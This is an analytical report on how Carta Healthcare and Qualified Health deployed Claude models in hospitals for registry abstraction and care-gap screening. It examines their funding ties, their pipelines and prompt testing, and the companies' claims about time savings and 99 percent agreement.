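# Early hospital deployments of Claude for Healthcare: Carta Healthcare and the University of Texas

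## The January 2026 announcements and the companies behind them

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, launched Claude for Healthcare on January 11, 2026. It is a set of tools that lets hospitals, insurers and health technology companies use Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models, for medical and administrative work. Around the same date, Anthropic presented two uses of its models in American hospitals. Carta Healthcare uses Claude to draft answers to standard questions about patients' past treatment, and trained staff check the drafts. Qualified Health uses Claude at the University of Texas to search for patients who may be missing a treatment that medical guidelines recommend.

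Both systems work from the electronic health record, a hospital's digital file of a patient's notes, test results, prescriptions and operation reports. Much of the record is free text, and one hospital may put in a fixed field what another puts in a doctor's note, so older software that looked for set patterns often failed. Any company that runs hospital records through a language model must also comply with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US law that governs the privacy and security of patient health information.

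### A question about the past and a patient in the present

Carta's work serves clinical registries, which are databases of standardized records on patients who share a condition or procedure. Hospitals use them to compare their results and improve care. Each registry has a fixed list of questions. Anthropic's case study *Carta Healthcare cuts clinical data processing time by 66% with Claude* gives the example of whether a surgical patient developed an infection within 30 days. To answer it, someone has to find the date of the operation, read what the hospital recorded in the following month, and decide whether it meets the registry's definition of an infection. This work is called clinical data abstraction, and the people who do it, often nurses, are called abstractors.

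Because the operation is over, a wrong answer affects the hospital's record rather than the patient's treatment. Anthropic's *How Carta Healthcare gets AI to reason like a clinical abstractor* (2026) describes the result as flawed data "that undermines the registry entirely". That is too strong for a single mistake among thousands of cases, but fair for mistakes that mostly skew the data in one direction. If software regularly overlooked infections that doctors noted at a later visit, a hospital's surgery would look safer than it was, and the registry would hide the problem it exists to reveal.

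The usual check on abstraction is inter-rater reliability (IRR), which measures how often two reviewers of the same case give the same answers. Two reviewers who miss the same note can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement also doesn't always mean that a reviewer made an error. Anthropic called IRR the industry's standard measure of accuracy, though it said in the same article that three abstractors can reach different but defensible answers on one cardiac case.

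Qualified Health looks for care gaps, which are differences between the care a guideline recommends for a patient and the care the patient receives. The second case study, Anthropic's *Qualified Health and the University of Texas System use Claude*, gives the example of a patient who learns she has heart failure and starts on medication, but whose drugs or doses do not match the latest guideline. Cardiologists in the same hospital know the guideline well but are unaware of her, and the software is supposed to put her on their list.

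An error here can affect a patient in two ways. The software may flag someone whose treatment is already right, perhaps because a doctor chose a low dose deliberately. That wastes a clinician's time, and harms the patient if the clinician acts on it. Or the software may miss someone who needs a change, who then stays on the weaker treatment. Justin Norden, Qualified Health's chief executive, told Anthropic that clinicians review every output against the source data. This protects patients against false flags but does much less about misses, because a patient the software misses never comes up for review.

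### The sequence in January

The Texas project became public before Anthropic's product did, in a release that mentions neither Anthropic nor Claude. On January 6, Qualified Health (2026) announced a partnership to bring generative AI to the health institutions of the University of Texas System, which serve more than two million patients a year. The plan included a chat tool for clinicians, AI agents for staff, clinical registries and tools for finding care gaps. The company said the plan built on pilots in San Antonio and at the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) in Galveston.

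Anthropic's launch followed on Sunday, January 11. In *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, Kahn (2026) reported that the company had timed it for the start of the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference, an annual meeting of the industry and its investors in San Francisco. OpenAI had announced its own health product days earlier, and Kahn did not think this was a coincidence.

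The conference opened on January 12, and that morning Anthropic streamed its own event, *The Briefing* (2026), with a half-hour keynote and half an hour of customers' executives. In *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI*, Buntz (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told how Claude had suspected a bacterial infection in his pregnant sister when her doctors thought it was viral. Buntz pointed out that this was a sample of one. Amodei also said that much was already possible in medicine but that security, legal matters and "software plumbing" stood in the way. Carta and Qualified Health were valuable to Anthropic partly because of these obstacles, since both had already gotten Claude through the hospitals' own reviews.

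In a release the same day, Carta Healthcare (2026) reported that its revenue had doubled in 2025, that it had signed 25 new contracts and that it had kept every client. It also said that its customers cut abstraction time by up to 66 percent, cut costs by half or more, and reached an IRR of 98 to 99 percent. The release mentioned neither Claude nor Anthropic. Carta credited "hybrid intelligence", its name for a workflow in which AI proposes answers and a clinician validates them. Anthropic's case study gives the same figures for time, costs and IRR, but presents them as what Carta achieves "with Claude". Both descriptions can be true, but the figures cover the whole workflow, including staff, and neither document separates out the model's share.

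The Texas case study came next. It appears between the January 6 and January 21 releases on Qualified Health's *Insights* page, which lists the company's announcements newest first. In the January 21 release, Qualified Health (2026) announced that it and Anthropic had "launched a landmark AI deployment" and that the system was live at the first site, UTMB, where it was looking for gaps in heart care. The two companies expected to add primary care and four other specialties by the end of 2026.

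The January 21 release reports "large cohorts" of previously unrecognized patients and a "high level of agreement" between clinicians and the software, but gives no number for either. Its quotations from Zain Kazmi, the UT System's chief digital and analytics officer, and Peter McCaffrey, UTMB's chief AI and digital officer, are word for word the same as in the January 6 release. There, they were speaking about the whole program, and the release did not mention Claude. McCaffrey discussed the heart screening directly in Anthropic's case study, which is better evidence that he supports it. The only new quotation from outside Qualified Health in the January 21 release came from Anthropic.

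### What Anthropic launched, and what the hospitals were using

Anthropic built Claude for Healthcare mainly out of connectors, which let Claude look things up in outside databases. The new ones cover Medicare's coverage rules, the ICD-10 codes for diagnoses and procedures, and the national register of healthcare providers. Organizations that must comply with HIPAA can now use Claude for Enterprise, the company's product for large customers, and can search PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, through it. The product also includes two "skills", or prepared instructions for a type of task. One helps programmers work with FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. The other is a template for reviewing prior authorization requests, which ask an insurer to agree in advance to pay for a treatment. Individual paying subscribers in the US can connect their own health records and fitness data.

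Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who heads Anthropic's life sciences work, said in Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* (2026), "These are not new models or even new products." According to the same article, the company also claimed that the offering includes models trained specifically for healthcare. Kauderer-Abrams's account is better supported, because Anthropic names no such model in its launch post and credits improvements in Claude's general abilities.

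Neither hospital deployment seems to depend on the new connectors. Neither case study mentions a healthcare connector, and most of them seem to have little use here. For example, knowing whether Medicare pays for an operation doesn't help determine whether the wound became infected. Carta reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers. Andrew Crowder, Carta's vice president of engineering, told Anthropic that none of the other models there reasoned as well about medical records. Carta's case study names Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both older than Opus 4.5, which was Anthropic's latest model at the launch. Qualified Health built its system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers.

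Anthropic still uses the product's name loosely enough to cover both companies. Its product page, *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, lists the Claude Platform as one way for healthcare customers to get access and includes Carta's praise for Claude on Bedrock among the testimonials. Executives also told Fierce Healthcare that healthcare organizations could now use Claude with protected health information "for the first time". That can only refer to Anthropic's own products, because Carta was already handling such information through Amazon. The results from both deployments are therefore evidence about Claude models inside other companies' software, and only indirect evidence about what Anthropic released on January 11.

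### Carta and its hospital investors

Matt Hollingsworth and Anna Brody founded Carta, the older of the two companies, in 2017 after research at Stanford. Anthropic traces the idea to slow manual data collection at Stanford Children's Hospital. Carta's first software used an earlier kind of language processing. The company switched to large language models because, as one of its managers told Anthropic, pattern matching could not substitute for clinical judgment. Its current abstraction software, Lighthouse, uses Claude. By April 2026, Carta supported more than 125 hospitals. It sells the software and also does abstraction for hospitals, so the person checking Claude's draft may work for the hospital or for Carta.

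Hospital systems own part of Carta Healthcare. In November 2022 the company raised $20 million from a group that included Mass General Brigham in Boston. The following year it brought the round to $25 million with money from two more systems, Memorial Hermann in Houston and UnityPoint Health in the Midwest. In May 2025 it raised another $18.25 million. UPMC Enterprises, the venture capital arm of the Pittsburgh system UPMC, led that round, and funds belonging to MemorialCare, UNC Health and Tampa General joined it.

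Of all these investors, only Mass General Brigham is clearly a customer too. Carta named it as both in the 2022 release, HIT Consultant (2022) carried the same customer list, and Elion's *Carta Healthcare*, an entry in a directory of health software, shows it among three verified customers. In its own 2025 announcement, UPMC Enterprises looked forward to a chance to "explore opportunities to implement" Carta's products, which suggests that UPMC was not yet a customer. In late 2024, it had also sold Carta a company called Realyze Intelligence, which matches patients to clinical trials. The funding announcements don't say whether the other health systems use the software. Some may well do so, since Carta's chief executive, Brent Dover, thanked the investing health systems for their "support and adoption of our solutions" without saying which had adopted what.

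A hospital that owns shares in its supplier gains when the supplier's figures look good, which matters when reading its testimonials. Carta Healthcare wrote that the hospital investments show a "strong alignment of incentives". On the other hand, a hospital that invests after seeing the product first-hand is arguably giving a more costly endorsement than a quotation. But Anthropic's main example, a system with 14 hospitals, is unnamed in the case study, so an outsider cannot tell whether it is an investor.

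Carta listed the American College of Cardiology as an investor in 2022 and 2023. The college is a less typical investor because it runs the NCDR, a family of cardiovascular registries, and Carta's business is filling in registries like these. The college is not listed among the investors in the 2025 round, but it may still hold its shares.

### Qualified Health and the question of Anthropic's money

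Qualified Health, founded in 2023, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Norden, a physician and computer scientist, previously ran Trustworthy AI, an algorithm safety company that the self-driving car firm Waymo bought. His co-founders include Kedar Mate, a former president of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, and, according to the company's *About Us* page, former data and AI executives from Haven and the insurer Elevance.

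Qualified Health raised $30 million in 2024 and another $125 million in March 2026, two months after the Texas announcements. New Enterprise Associates, a venture capital firm, led the second round. Executives put the company's value at between $500 million and $1 billion, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Qualified Health locks in $125M in fresh funding to scale enterprise AI* (2026). That article reports 400,000 users for the platform, while Qualified Health (2026) claimed more than 500,000 in its own release on the round. The lower figure also appears in the January releases and may be out of date. Both figures cover all the company's products and hospital customers, so they don't show how many clinicians use the Claude screening.

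Accounts of the March round differ on whether Anthropic itself invested. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Qualified Health in the deal, lists "Anthropic, Menlo Ventures' Anthology fund", as though they were two investors. Fierce Healthcare has "Anthropic and Menlo Ventures' Anthology fund", which could mean two investors or one joint fund. Healthcare Innovation's *Qualified Health Gets More Funding, Adds Health System Customers* lists only the fund and describes it as created in partnership with Anthropic.

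The company's own account supports the last version. Qualified Health's *The Next Chapter of Healthcare and the Work Ahead* (2026) and its press release both name the Anthology Fund and do not name Anthropic separately. When the fund launched, Anthropic described it as a $100 million initiative "financed by Menlo". Anthropic gives the startups access to its products and research, and $25,000 each in free credits for its models. Fenwick was close to the deal, so its wording deserves some weight, but it refers readers to the company announcement, which does not list Anthropic as a separate investor. Most likely, some accounts mistakenly listed the shared fund as two investors, and Anthropic holds no direct stake from this round.

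The two companies still have close financial ties. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched a $100 million investment fund for AI startups* notes that Menlo is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, so Menlo profits if hospitals buy Qualified Health's software and again if that software runs on Claude. Anthropic earns money when its customers use its models, and it has paid to promote the Texas work. Anthropic's *How health systems navigate patient data with Claude*, which describes the UTMB screening, is a sponsored article on the news site Axios. Carta and Qualified Health also share a backer, Frist Cressey Ventures, whose managing partner Navid Farzad sits on Carta's board as a director or observer.

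The university has its own reasons to want the screening to succeed. The screening is part of UT REAL Health AI, the UT System's program for introducing AI at its health institutions. The system obtained $25 million for the program after a request to the legislature, according to UT System's *UT REAL Health AI Launch*. McCaffrey chairs the program. He is also the senior official for AI at UTMB, where the software first went live, and the university's main public source on how well it works.

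## How Carta's Lighthouse software answers a registry question

Anthropic illustrates how Carta's Lighthouse software works with the question "What was the patient's most recent glucose value before the procedure?" Hospitals measure glucose, or blood sugar, so often that a record may contain dozens of values, and only one is the right answer. An abstractor working by hand would find out when the procedure started, open the lab results and read backwards from that time to the first glucose value. Lighthouse follows much the same steps, using Claude to read the record.

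Anthropic's two articles about Carta describe these steps only in general terms. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. For that study, two Carta employees and two Stanford researchers who advise the company tested Claude on questions from two NCDR registries at two hospitals. They listed the documents Claude received for each group of questions. The live product may work differently in places, but the study is the most detailed public account of how Carta sets up a question.

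### Finding the last glucose value

Lighthouse first needs the procedure's start time. In the study, this was itself a registry question, and Claude searched each patient's whole record to answer it. It got the time right for 22 of 25 patients. Anthropic doesn't explain whether Lighthouse uses an answer like this or reads the time from a fixed field in the hospital's system. If it uses Claude's answer, a mistake would carry over to the glucose question and every other question with the same cutoff. A patient who has two procedures has two start times, and Carta told Anthropic that it still planned to work on cases with multiple procedures.

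For each patient, the software then writes the start time into the prompt, the instructions that Claude receives, and asks for the most recent glucose result before that time. Neither of Anthropic's articles makes clear whether Lighthouse also removes later results before Claude sees the record. If it doesn't, Claude has to compare the times itself and could choose a later result by mistake.

The next step is to choose the documents Claude will read. For the study, experienced abstractors assigned each group of questions to a set of documents. They assigned twelve questions, on measures such as potassium and hemoglobin, to a set of lab results and diagnostic reports. A glucose question would belong there too, because the set included metabolic panels, the routine blood tests that measure glucose. Limiting Claude to this set excludes hundreds of irrelevant notes, but Claude would miss a glucose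 result that a nurse measured at the bedside and recorded only in a note.

The rest of the prompt in the study was short. It told Claude to act as a clinical abstractor, quoted the registry's definition of the question, and specified the answer format. Where the registry allows only certain answers, Claude had to pick one of them or decline. A standing instruction told Claude to answer when confident and decline otherwise.

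According to Anthropic, Claude reads the documents in two phases. In the first, Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the relevant information, which for this question would be the glucose values and their times. In the second, Sonnet combined the evidence, scored and ranked it, and drafted an answer. There is little evidence to combine when the answer comes from a single table of lab results. The second phase matters more for a question such as whether the patient ever had a heart attack, where one note may contradict another and the best evidence may come from a visit years earlier.

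Lighthouse then shows the abstractor the suggested value, Claude's reasons for choosing it, and citations to the record. In Dover (2026), *Why Autonomous AI Is Failing and Hybrid Models Are Winning*, Carta's chief executive describes a division of labor in which the software brings up the relevant parts of the record and points out gaps and conflicts, and clinicians "validate, correct, and refine" what it produces. For the glucose value, the abstractor can open the lab result and compare its time with the start of the procedure. She also has to confirm the start time, because Claude can read the lab table correctly and still choose the wrong value if the cutoff is wrong. She can't count on Claude to leave a blank when it is unsure, since it rarely declined to answer in Carta's study, even on questions it usually got wrong.

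Once the abstractor approves the answer, it can go to the registry. Registries check incoming data, but Carta Healthcare (2026) warned in a June press release that data can pass submission and still contain errors. An automatic check would probably accept a glucose value from an hour after the procedure because the number is plausible, so the abstractor is the last person likely to catch the error.

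### Weight after surgery and aspirin at discharge

Weight raises the same timing problem. The latest weight in the record may date from two days after the operation, by which time fluids given during surgery may have changed it. If the registry requires a weight from before the procedure, the later one doesn't count, even if it is accurate. Carta again addresses this by giving Claude the start time, but in its study Claude gave the wrong weight or none for 7 of 25 patients. Matheson and colleagues don't report what went wrong in those cases, so timing may not have been the cause.

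Aspirin is harder because a cutoff time doesn't settle the question. A heart patient may take aspirin at home, get another dose in the hospital, and leave with a prescription for more. When a registry asks whether the hospital prescribed aspirin at discharge, only the prescription counts. The study's document set for medication questions contained orders, records of doses given, statements of what the patient was taking, and discharge summaries, so Claude had to separate the right evidence from the misleading evidence. A tablet given an hour before the patient goes home is still a hospital dose. If a doctor tells a patient to keep taking the aspirin she already has, without writing a new prescription, Claude would need the registry's definition to decide whether that counts.

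### The models Carta uses now

Haiku 3.5 dates from 2024 and Sonnet 4 from 2025. The best public evidence that Carta has changed models is the August 2026 study, in which it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the more complex questions and kept Haiku 3.5 for the simpler ones. Matheson and colleagues don't say that the live software uses the same pair. They describe Claude answering each question once from the documents it received, and don't mention a second phase. Carta may have changed its pipeline since Anthropic wrote about it, or it may have used a simpler version for the test.

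In Anthropic's case study, Crowder, Carta's head of engineering, praised Amazon Bedrock for "rapid and secure deployment of the newest models". Keeping a 2024 model in a 2026 study doesn't fit that description well, but there are sensible reasons for it. A small model may be good enough to copy a date of birth. Changing models is risky because the same prompt may perform differently after an update, as Crowder (2025) explains in *Beyond Proof of Concept*. A single cardiac registry can have more than 200 questions, so replacing a model means retesting many prompts.

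### Why fixed rules failed and what replaced them

At a hospital that keeps lab results and procedure times in fixed fields, a simple rule could answer the glucose question without a language model. The same rule fails at a hospital where staff record the procedure's start time in the text of an operation note. It may also fail at the first hospital after a software upgrade. Crowder told Anthropic that traditional ways of extracting hospital data are "notoriously brittle" for these reasons.

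Carta's earlier language processing could search free text, but pattern matching has trouble with a sentence like "no aspirin at discharge because of bleeding", which contains the phrase "aspirin at discharge" and means the opposite. A program can have a rule for "no", but it also needs rules for "held", "stopped" and "allergic", and doctors will always use some wordings that the rules miss. A large language model can usually interpret such a sentence without a separate rule for each wording.

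It is hard to tell how much Carta gained from the switch. Xsolis, a health technology company, summarized a podcast interview in which Carta's Greg Miller said accuracy improved "from 20-30% to 95%". The summary doesn't define accuracy or name the registries. It also gives 1999 as the year Carta started work, 18 years before the company was founded. The 95 percent figure is higher than the roughly 90 percent Carta measured in a later study. The interview is decent evidence that Carta was unhappy with its old system, but its numbers deserve little weight.

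Carta's engineers say that once they had a language model, most of the difficulty was in choosing what it reads, which Anthropic calls context engineering. Matthew Mazzanti, a software engineering manager at Carta, told Anthropic that a straightforward prompt works if the model has the right context, meaning the right documents from the right period, in the right order of priority. Without that, he said, even a perfectly written prompt gives bad answers.

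In the first part of Carta's study, Claude went through the records of three patients and listed every source that might help answer each question. It found an average of 25 sources for a lab question and judged that it could answer from 79 percent of them. For a question about the patient's history and risk factors, it found an average of 89 possible sources and judged that it could use 42 percent. History questions averaged 157 sources for one patient and 25 for another. The abstractors used these results to draw up the document sets.

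This makes Mazzanti's claim plausible but doesn't prove it. The best support is earlier research from outside Carta, cited by Matheson and colleagues, in which language models made worse diagnoses when they received more of a patient's chart. The order of the information also mattered. Carta hasn't published a test comparing answers to the same questions from the whole record and from selected documents. In its study, the questions Claude answered from the whole record were about arrival, discharge and procedure times. Hospital documents often give conflicting times, so those conflicts could have caused Claude's errors as easily as the amount of text.

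Crowder also puts more weight on wording than Mazzanti does. He argues that phrasing affects how accurately a model responds, and compares writing a prompt to writing a love letter, which has to suit its recipient. The two views are fairly compatible. Claude can't find a glucose value in a document it never received, however the prompt is worded. For the aspirin question, though, Claude receives the right and wrong evidence together, so a clear statement of what counts as a discharge prescription may be most of what it needs to answer correctly.

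Carta still uses rules, in the form of document sets that determine where Claude looks, but it leaves the interpretation to the model. Broad rules like these should transfer more easily between hospitals, since every hospital has lab results and discharge summaries, even if their names differ between record systems. Carta drew up the sets at one hospital and used them at another with a different record system. The sets can still leave out the document that contains the answer. Crowder describes a more flexible approach, in which a model that can't find the answer in a note can itself search a medication log or another database. In the study, Claude had only the documents assigned to each question.

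### Corrections that take effect the same day

If the software keeps returning the wrong weight, an abstractor can tell Carta why. For example, the software may be using a weight from the recovery ward, or the prompt may omit a common exception. According to Anthropic, Carta's team adds the abstractor's explanation to the prompt and releases the new version the same day. Hannah Glaser, who manages AI applications at Carta, said that registry work that once took months of engineering and quality checks "now ships in a week".

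This is an advantage over the old method, in which a programmer had to turn the abstractor's explanation into code, but it also makes it easier to release a bad change. Suppose an abstractor at one hospital finds that weights in the anesthesia record are usually copied from an earlier visit, and Carta fixes that hospital's answers by telling Claude to ignore them. At another hospital, the anesthesia record may be the only place where staff write down a new weight before surgery, so the same instruction would introduce errors there.

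Carta could avoid this by keeping separate prompts for each hospital, but it would then have many more prompts to maintain, and Crowder told Anthropic that the company wanted to get away from "fragile, site-specific processes". If hospitals share a prompt, Carta needs to test each revision on past cases from several of them, using answers that abstractors have already agreed on. The test should include cases that the old prompt got right, because a fix can break those. It should also include deliberately chosen rare situations, since a small random sample will probably miss them.

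The number of test cases also matters. A prompt that is wrong 11 percent of the time would still get 25 cases in a row right about once in 20 tries. Carta's main study had 25 patients, so even a perfect score on a test of that size would leave considerable doubt about a single question. To rule out an error rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, Carta would need about 300 cases without a mistake. The software can process past cases quickly, so Carta could run a large test and still release on the same day, provided it has already collected enough reliable answers.

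Someone should first check that the correction is right. Even careful abstractors can disagree, and one hospital's custom may not match the registry's definition. Dover (2026), in *Why AI-Assisted 100% Registry Review Is Essential for Clinical Data Integrity*, cites research in which the same abstractor applied definitions differently as the work went on. A second abstractor, preferably from another hospital, could compare the correction with the registry's wording before it reaches everyone.

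Mazzanti advises other companies to build a detailed evaluation system early, so that they can trace a wrong answer to the prompt, the context or a failure to retrieve a document. Carta presumably has such a system, but neither he nor Glaser told Anthropic how many cases a new prompt must pass, or whether those cases come from more than one hospital. According to Anthropic's case study, Carta can test prompt changes "in production the same day", which suggests that at least some testing happens on live cases.

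Live testing is less risky because an abstractor checks each answer before submission. But she has to notice the mistake, and the abstractor at the second hospital may not know that anyone changed the prompt. The registries' audits are a weak backup because, as Dover points out, they cover only a sample of cases. Dover's example is accredited cancer programs, which must review at least 10 percent of their cases each year. If a bad prompt spoiled 20 cases before someone corrected it, a random 10 percent sample would miss all of them about one time in eight. On average it would include two, which reviewers might easily take for ordinary human mistakes.

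Dover proposes having AI help review every case, a service his company is well placed to sell. This would reveal errors that a sample misses. But if the reviewing software used the same faulty prompt, it would probably repeat the wrong answer. A full review is a much better test of a prompt change when a person or a separately built system does the second reading.

### Carta's reasons for choosing Claude

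Carta gave Anthropic three reasons for choosing Claude. This account comes entirely from the two companies. The deciding factor was security, because Bedrock offered privacy protections for patient data and an assurance that nobody would use customers' data to train models. The second reason was Claude's reasoning about medical records. The third was Anthropic's published research on bias and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Crowder said this research helped Carta pass hospitals' AI reviews.

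Carta compared Claude with other models on Bedrock, so security explains its choice of Bedrock better than its choice of Claude. The main reasons for choosing Claude are therefore its skill with records and the published research. Carta hasn't named the models it rejected or released the results of the comparison, and any ranking from that time may be out of date. The research is a more unusual reason and quite a believable one, because a hospital's review board has to judge a model it can't inspect. Published studies can reassure the board about how Anthropic trains and tests its models in general, but they can't show whether Claude will find the right glucose value in that hospital's records.

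### More registries in 2026

On June 16, 2026, Carta Healthcare announced that Lighthouse supported 21 additional registries. They belong to eight families, in areas including heart disease, chest surgery, general surgery, blood vessels, cancer and childbirth. Carta as a whole works with more than 70 registries.

According to the release, each registry needs its own clinical logic. Dover said AI that works for one registry will not necessarily work for another. Betsy Castillo, who heads abstraction at Carta and co-authored the August study, said a cardiac case follows a completely different logic from a trauma case or a newborn's. AI built without knowledge of that logic "still produces answers", she said, but they miss the clinical context. One registry might want the last glucose value before a procedure, while another might want the highest value on the first day in the hospital. Claude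 could therefore read every lab result correctly and still report the wrong one.

Carta uses this argument against general-purpose AI products. It is fair, but it applies equally to Carta's own expansion. If success with one registry is weak evidence of success with the next, each of the 21 needs a separate test, and the June release gives only the company's usual overall figures. Matheson and colleagues similarly wrote in August that other registries and later models would need their own evaluation. Their study covered two cardiac registries from the same family, so its results can't be assumed to hold for trauma or childbirth registries.

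Cancer is an example of how much may have to change. Health IT Answers' *Health IT Business News* (2026) reported that Carta announced Lighthouse for Oncology, a version for cancer registries, in July 2026. Carta had already bought Realyze Intelligence, a deal that UPMC Enterprises' *Realyze Intelligence Acquired by Carta Healthcare to Power Oncology Research* (2024) linked to cancer research. The June expansion had also included oncology, and it isn't clear how much of the July product was new.

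A cancer registry follows a patient from diagnosis through treatment and often for years afterwards. The pathology report may come from one hospital and the radiation records from another, and a later scan can change doctors' view of how far the disease had spread. The start of a single procedure is no longer a convenient cutoff, so Carta has to decide for each question which dates count and which later findings may revise an earlier answer, then write those rules into the context and the prompts.

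## Carta's reported savings at a 14-hospital surgical program

Anthropic's main evidence that Lighthouse saves time comes from a single customer, an unnamed 14-hospital health system that abstracts more than 22,000 operations a year for the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), the American College of Surgeons' surgical quality registry. According to Anthropic's case study, each case used to take about 30 minutes, or 11,000 hours a year in total. Routine cases now take 15 to 22 minutes, the hardest take 90 minutes instead of five or six hours, and the system's inter-rater reliability is "consistently at 99%".

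### What NSQIP collects and how it samples

NSQIP collects more than 150 variables on each operation, according to the American College of Surgeons' *User Guide for the 2024 ACS NSQIP Participant Use Data File (PUF)* (2025). The variables cover the patient's risk factors before surgery, the operation itself, and any death or complication in the next 30 days.

Most larger hospitals submit only a sample of their operations. They choose cases in eight-day cycles, each starting one day later in the week than the last, so that every day of the week gets an equal chance over time. Some common procedures, such as hernia repairs and gallbladder removals, are limited to three per cycle. The American College of Surgeons' *Frequently Asked Questions about ACS NSQIP* estimates that a hospital with one full-time abstractor will submit about 1,680 cases a year. The 14 hospitals average about 1,570 each,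 so their caseload is ordinary for the program.

That estimate also allows a rough check on the 30-minute figure. At 30 minutes each, 1,680 cases take 840 hours, less than half of a 2,000-hour working year. NSQIP abstractors have other duties, including annual certification and following up on patients after discharge, but the gap is large. The 30 minutes may cover only the time spent reading the chart. If so, halving it would save about a fifth of a full-time abstractor's year.

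### The reported hours and the 66 percent

Cutting the time per case from 30 minutes to between 15 and 22 is a reduction of 27 to 50 percent. Over 22,000 cases a year, that would save about 2,930 to 5,500 hours. The case study reports higher savings of 3,667 to 6,050 hours.

| Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine case | 30 minutes | 15–22 minutes | 27–50% |
| Complex case | 5–6 hours | 90 minutes | 70–75% |
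| Whole program, from the reported savings | 11,000 hours | 4,950–7,333 hours | 33–55% |
| Routine case, if it once took an hour | 60 minutes | 15–22 minutes | 63–75% |

Complex cases could explain the difference. Each one saves 3.5 to 4.5 hours, so 130 to 220 of them a year, at most 1 percent of the caseload, would be enough. But the low and high ends of the reported savings are almost exactly one third and 55 percent of 11,000 hours. It seems more likely that someone applied two percentages to the yearly total than that anyone added up individual case times. The range would then be an estimate, and Anthropic doesn't explain where the percentages came from.

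None of these figures matches the advertised "up to 66%". Routine cases improve by at most 50 percent, the whole program by at most 55 percent, and complex cases by at least 70 percent. A mix of routine and complex cases could average 66 percent, but even on the most favorable figures, about one case in eight would have to be complex. With that mix, the manual work would have taken more than 26,000 hours a year, not 11,000.

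The reported saving of two thirds most likely comes from cutting a one-hour case to 20 minutes. Elsewhere in the case study, Anthropic puts the average manual case at one hour, and its April article says a routine case can take 60 minutes. But at an hour each, 22,000 cases would take 22,000 hours, twice the total that the case study gives. A hospital whose abstractors already finish a case in 30 minutes should expect savings closer to the 27 to 50 percent range.

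The 66 percent figure is also older than the system that Anthropic describes. In a press release of January 15, 2025, Carta Healthcare (2025) already advertised a two-thirds cut in time per case, a cost reduction of more than half, and an IRR of 98 to 99 percent. The release doesn't mention Claude. Claude Sonnet 4, which runs much of the pipeline that Anthropic credits, came out in May 2025. Carta may have measured the same results again with the new model, but neither company has published such a measurement.

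### What the 50 percent cost saving includes

Anthropic's headline claim of more than 50 percent cost savings isn't specifically about the 14 hospitals. Their reported hours fell by 33 to 55 percent, so even if wages were the only cost, savings would reach 50 percent only near the top of that range. The hospitals also have to pay Carta, connect the software to their records and train staff to use it. If those costs came to a tenth of the original wage bill, the net saving would be 23 to 45 percent.

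Carta has described a 50 percent saving at another customer in more detail. Greg Miller, its vice president of business development, told Pulse 2.0 (2025) that a large health system hired the company in 2021 to clear a backlog in its cardiovascular registries. The hospital's abstraction team shrank from nine people to three as staff left or were reassigned, and abstraction costs fell by half. If the nine earned similar pay, the team's wages fell by two thirds. The difference between the two reductions, about a sixth of the original cost, may be roughly what the hospital pays Carta.

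It is unclear how much of that saving came from AI, and the work began two years before Anthropic released Claude. Carta employs more than 200 abstractors, and Miller said that at first they were the main users of its technology. The hospital may have saved money largely by moving work from its own payroll to a specialist company. That would be a good reason to hire Carta, but the reported saving doesn't show what a hospital would save by giving Lighthouse to its existing staff.

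### Why 99 percent agreement is not 99 percent accuracy

The subtitle of Anthropic's April article says that Carta's team "reached 99% accuracy", but the only support in the text is an inter-rater reliability (IRR) of 98 to 99 percent. In January 2025, Carta more accurately described IRR as "a measure of data abstraction consistency and dependability". Mistakes that both reviewers make count as agreement, and they become more likely when both start from the same draft by Claude.

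Agreement is a better measure of accuracy when one reviewer is an expert auditor whose answers everyone accepts as correct. Even then, the agreement rate can be high when performance on rare events is poor, and most surgical complications are rare. For example, if two reviewers read the same 1,000 cases and each reports complications in 20, but only 10 of those cases are the same, they agree on 98% of all cases.

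| | Second reviewer reports a complication | Second reviewer reports none |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer reports a complication | 10 | 10 |
| First reviewer reports none | 10 | 970 |

The two reviewers agree on 980 cases, or 98 percent, but they agree on only 10 of the 30 patients whom at least one of them flagged. If the first reviewer is right every time, the second has missed half of the complications and reported 10 that never happened. The hospital's complication rate would still look correct, at 2 percent, because the errors cancel out.

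Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement two reviewers would reach by chance. Here each reviewer says "no complication" 98 percent of the time, so they would agree by chance on 96.08 percent of cases (0.98 × 0.98 plus 0.02 × 0.02). Kappa is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A second reviewer who answered "no complication" every time without opening a chart would also agree with the first on 98 percent of cases, but kappa would be 0.

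Real reviews show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Quality of Pharmaceutical Care in Surgical Patients*, two reviewers applied 27 quality measures to 50 test patients. They agreed 98 percent of the time on which measures applied, with a kappa of 0.92. They agreed 96.9 percent of the time on whether the care met the measures, but kappa was only 0.74.

A few disagreements about a rare event can lower kappa sharply, so *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* recommends also reporting a second statistic that is less sensitive to rarity, and giving the results for each question. In that study, three specialists judged the same 117 emergency records. The share of patients with an inappropriate catheter was 0.9, 8.5 or 25.6 percent, depending on the specialist, and two of the ten checklist questions accounted for the spread.

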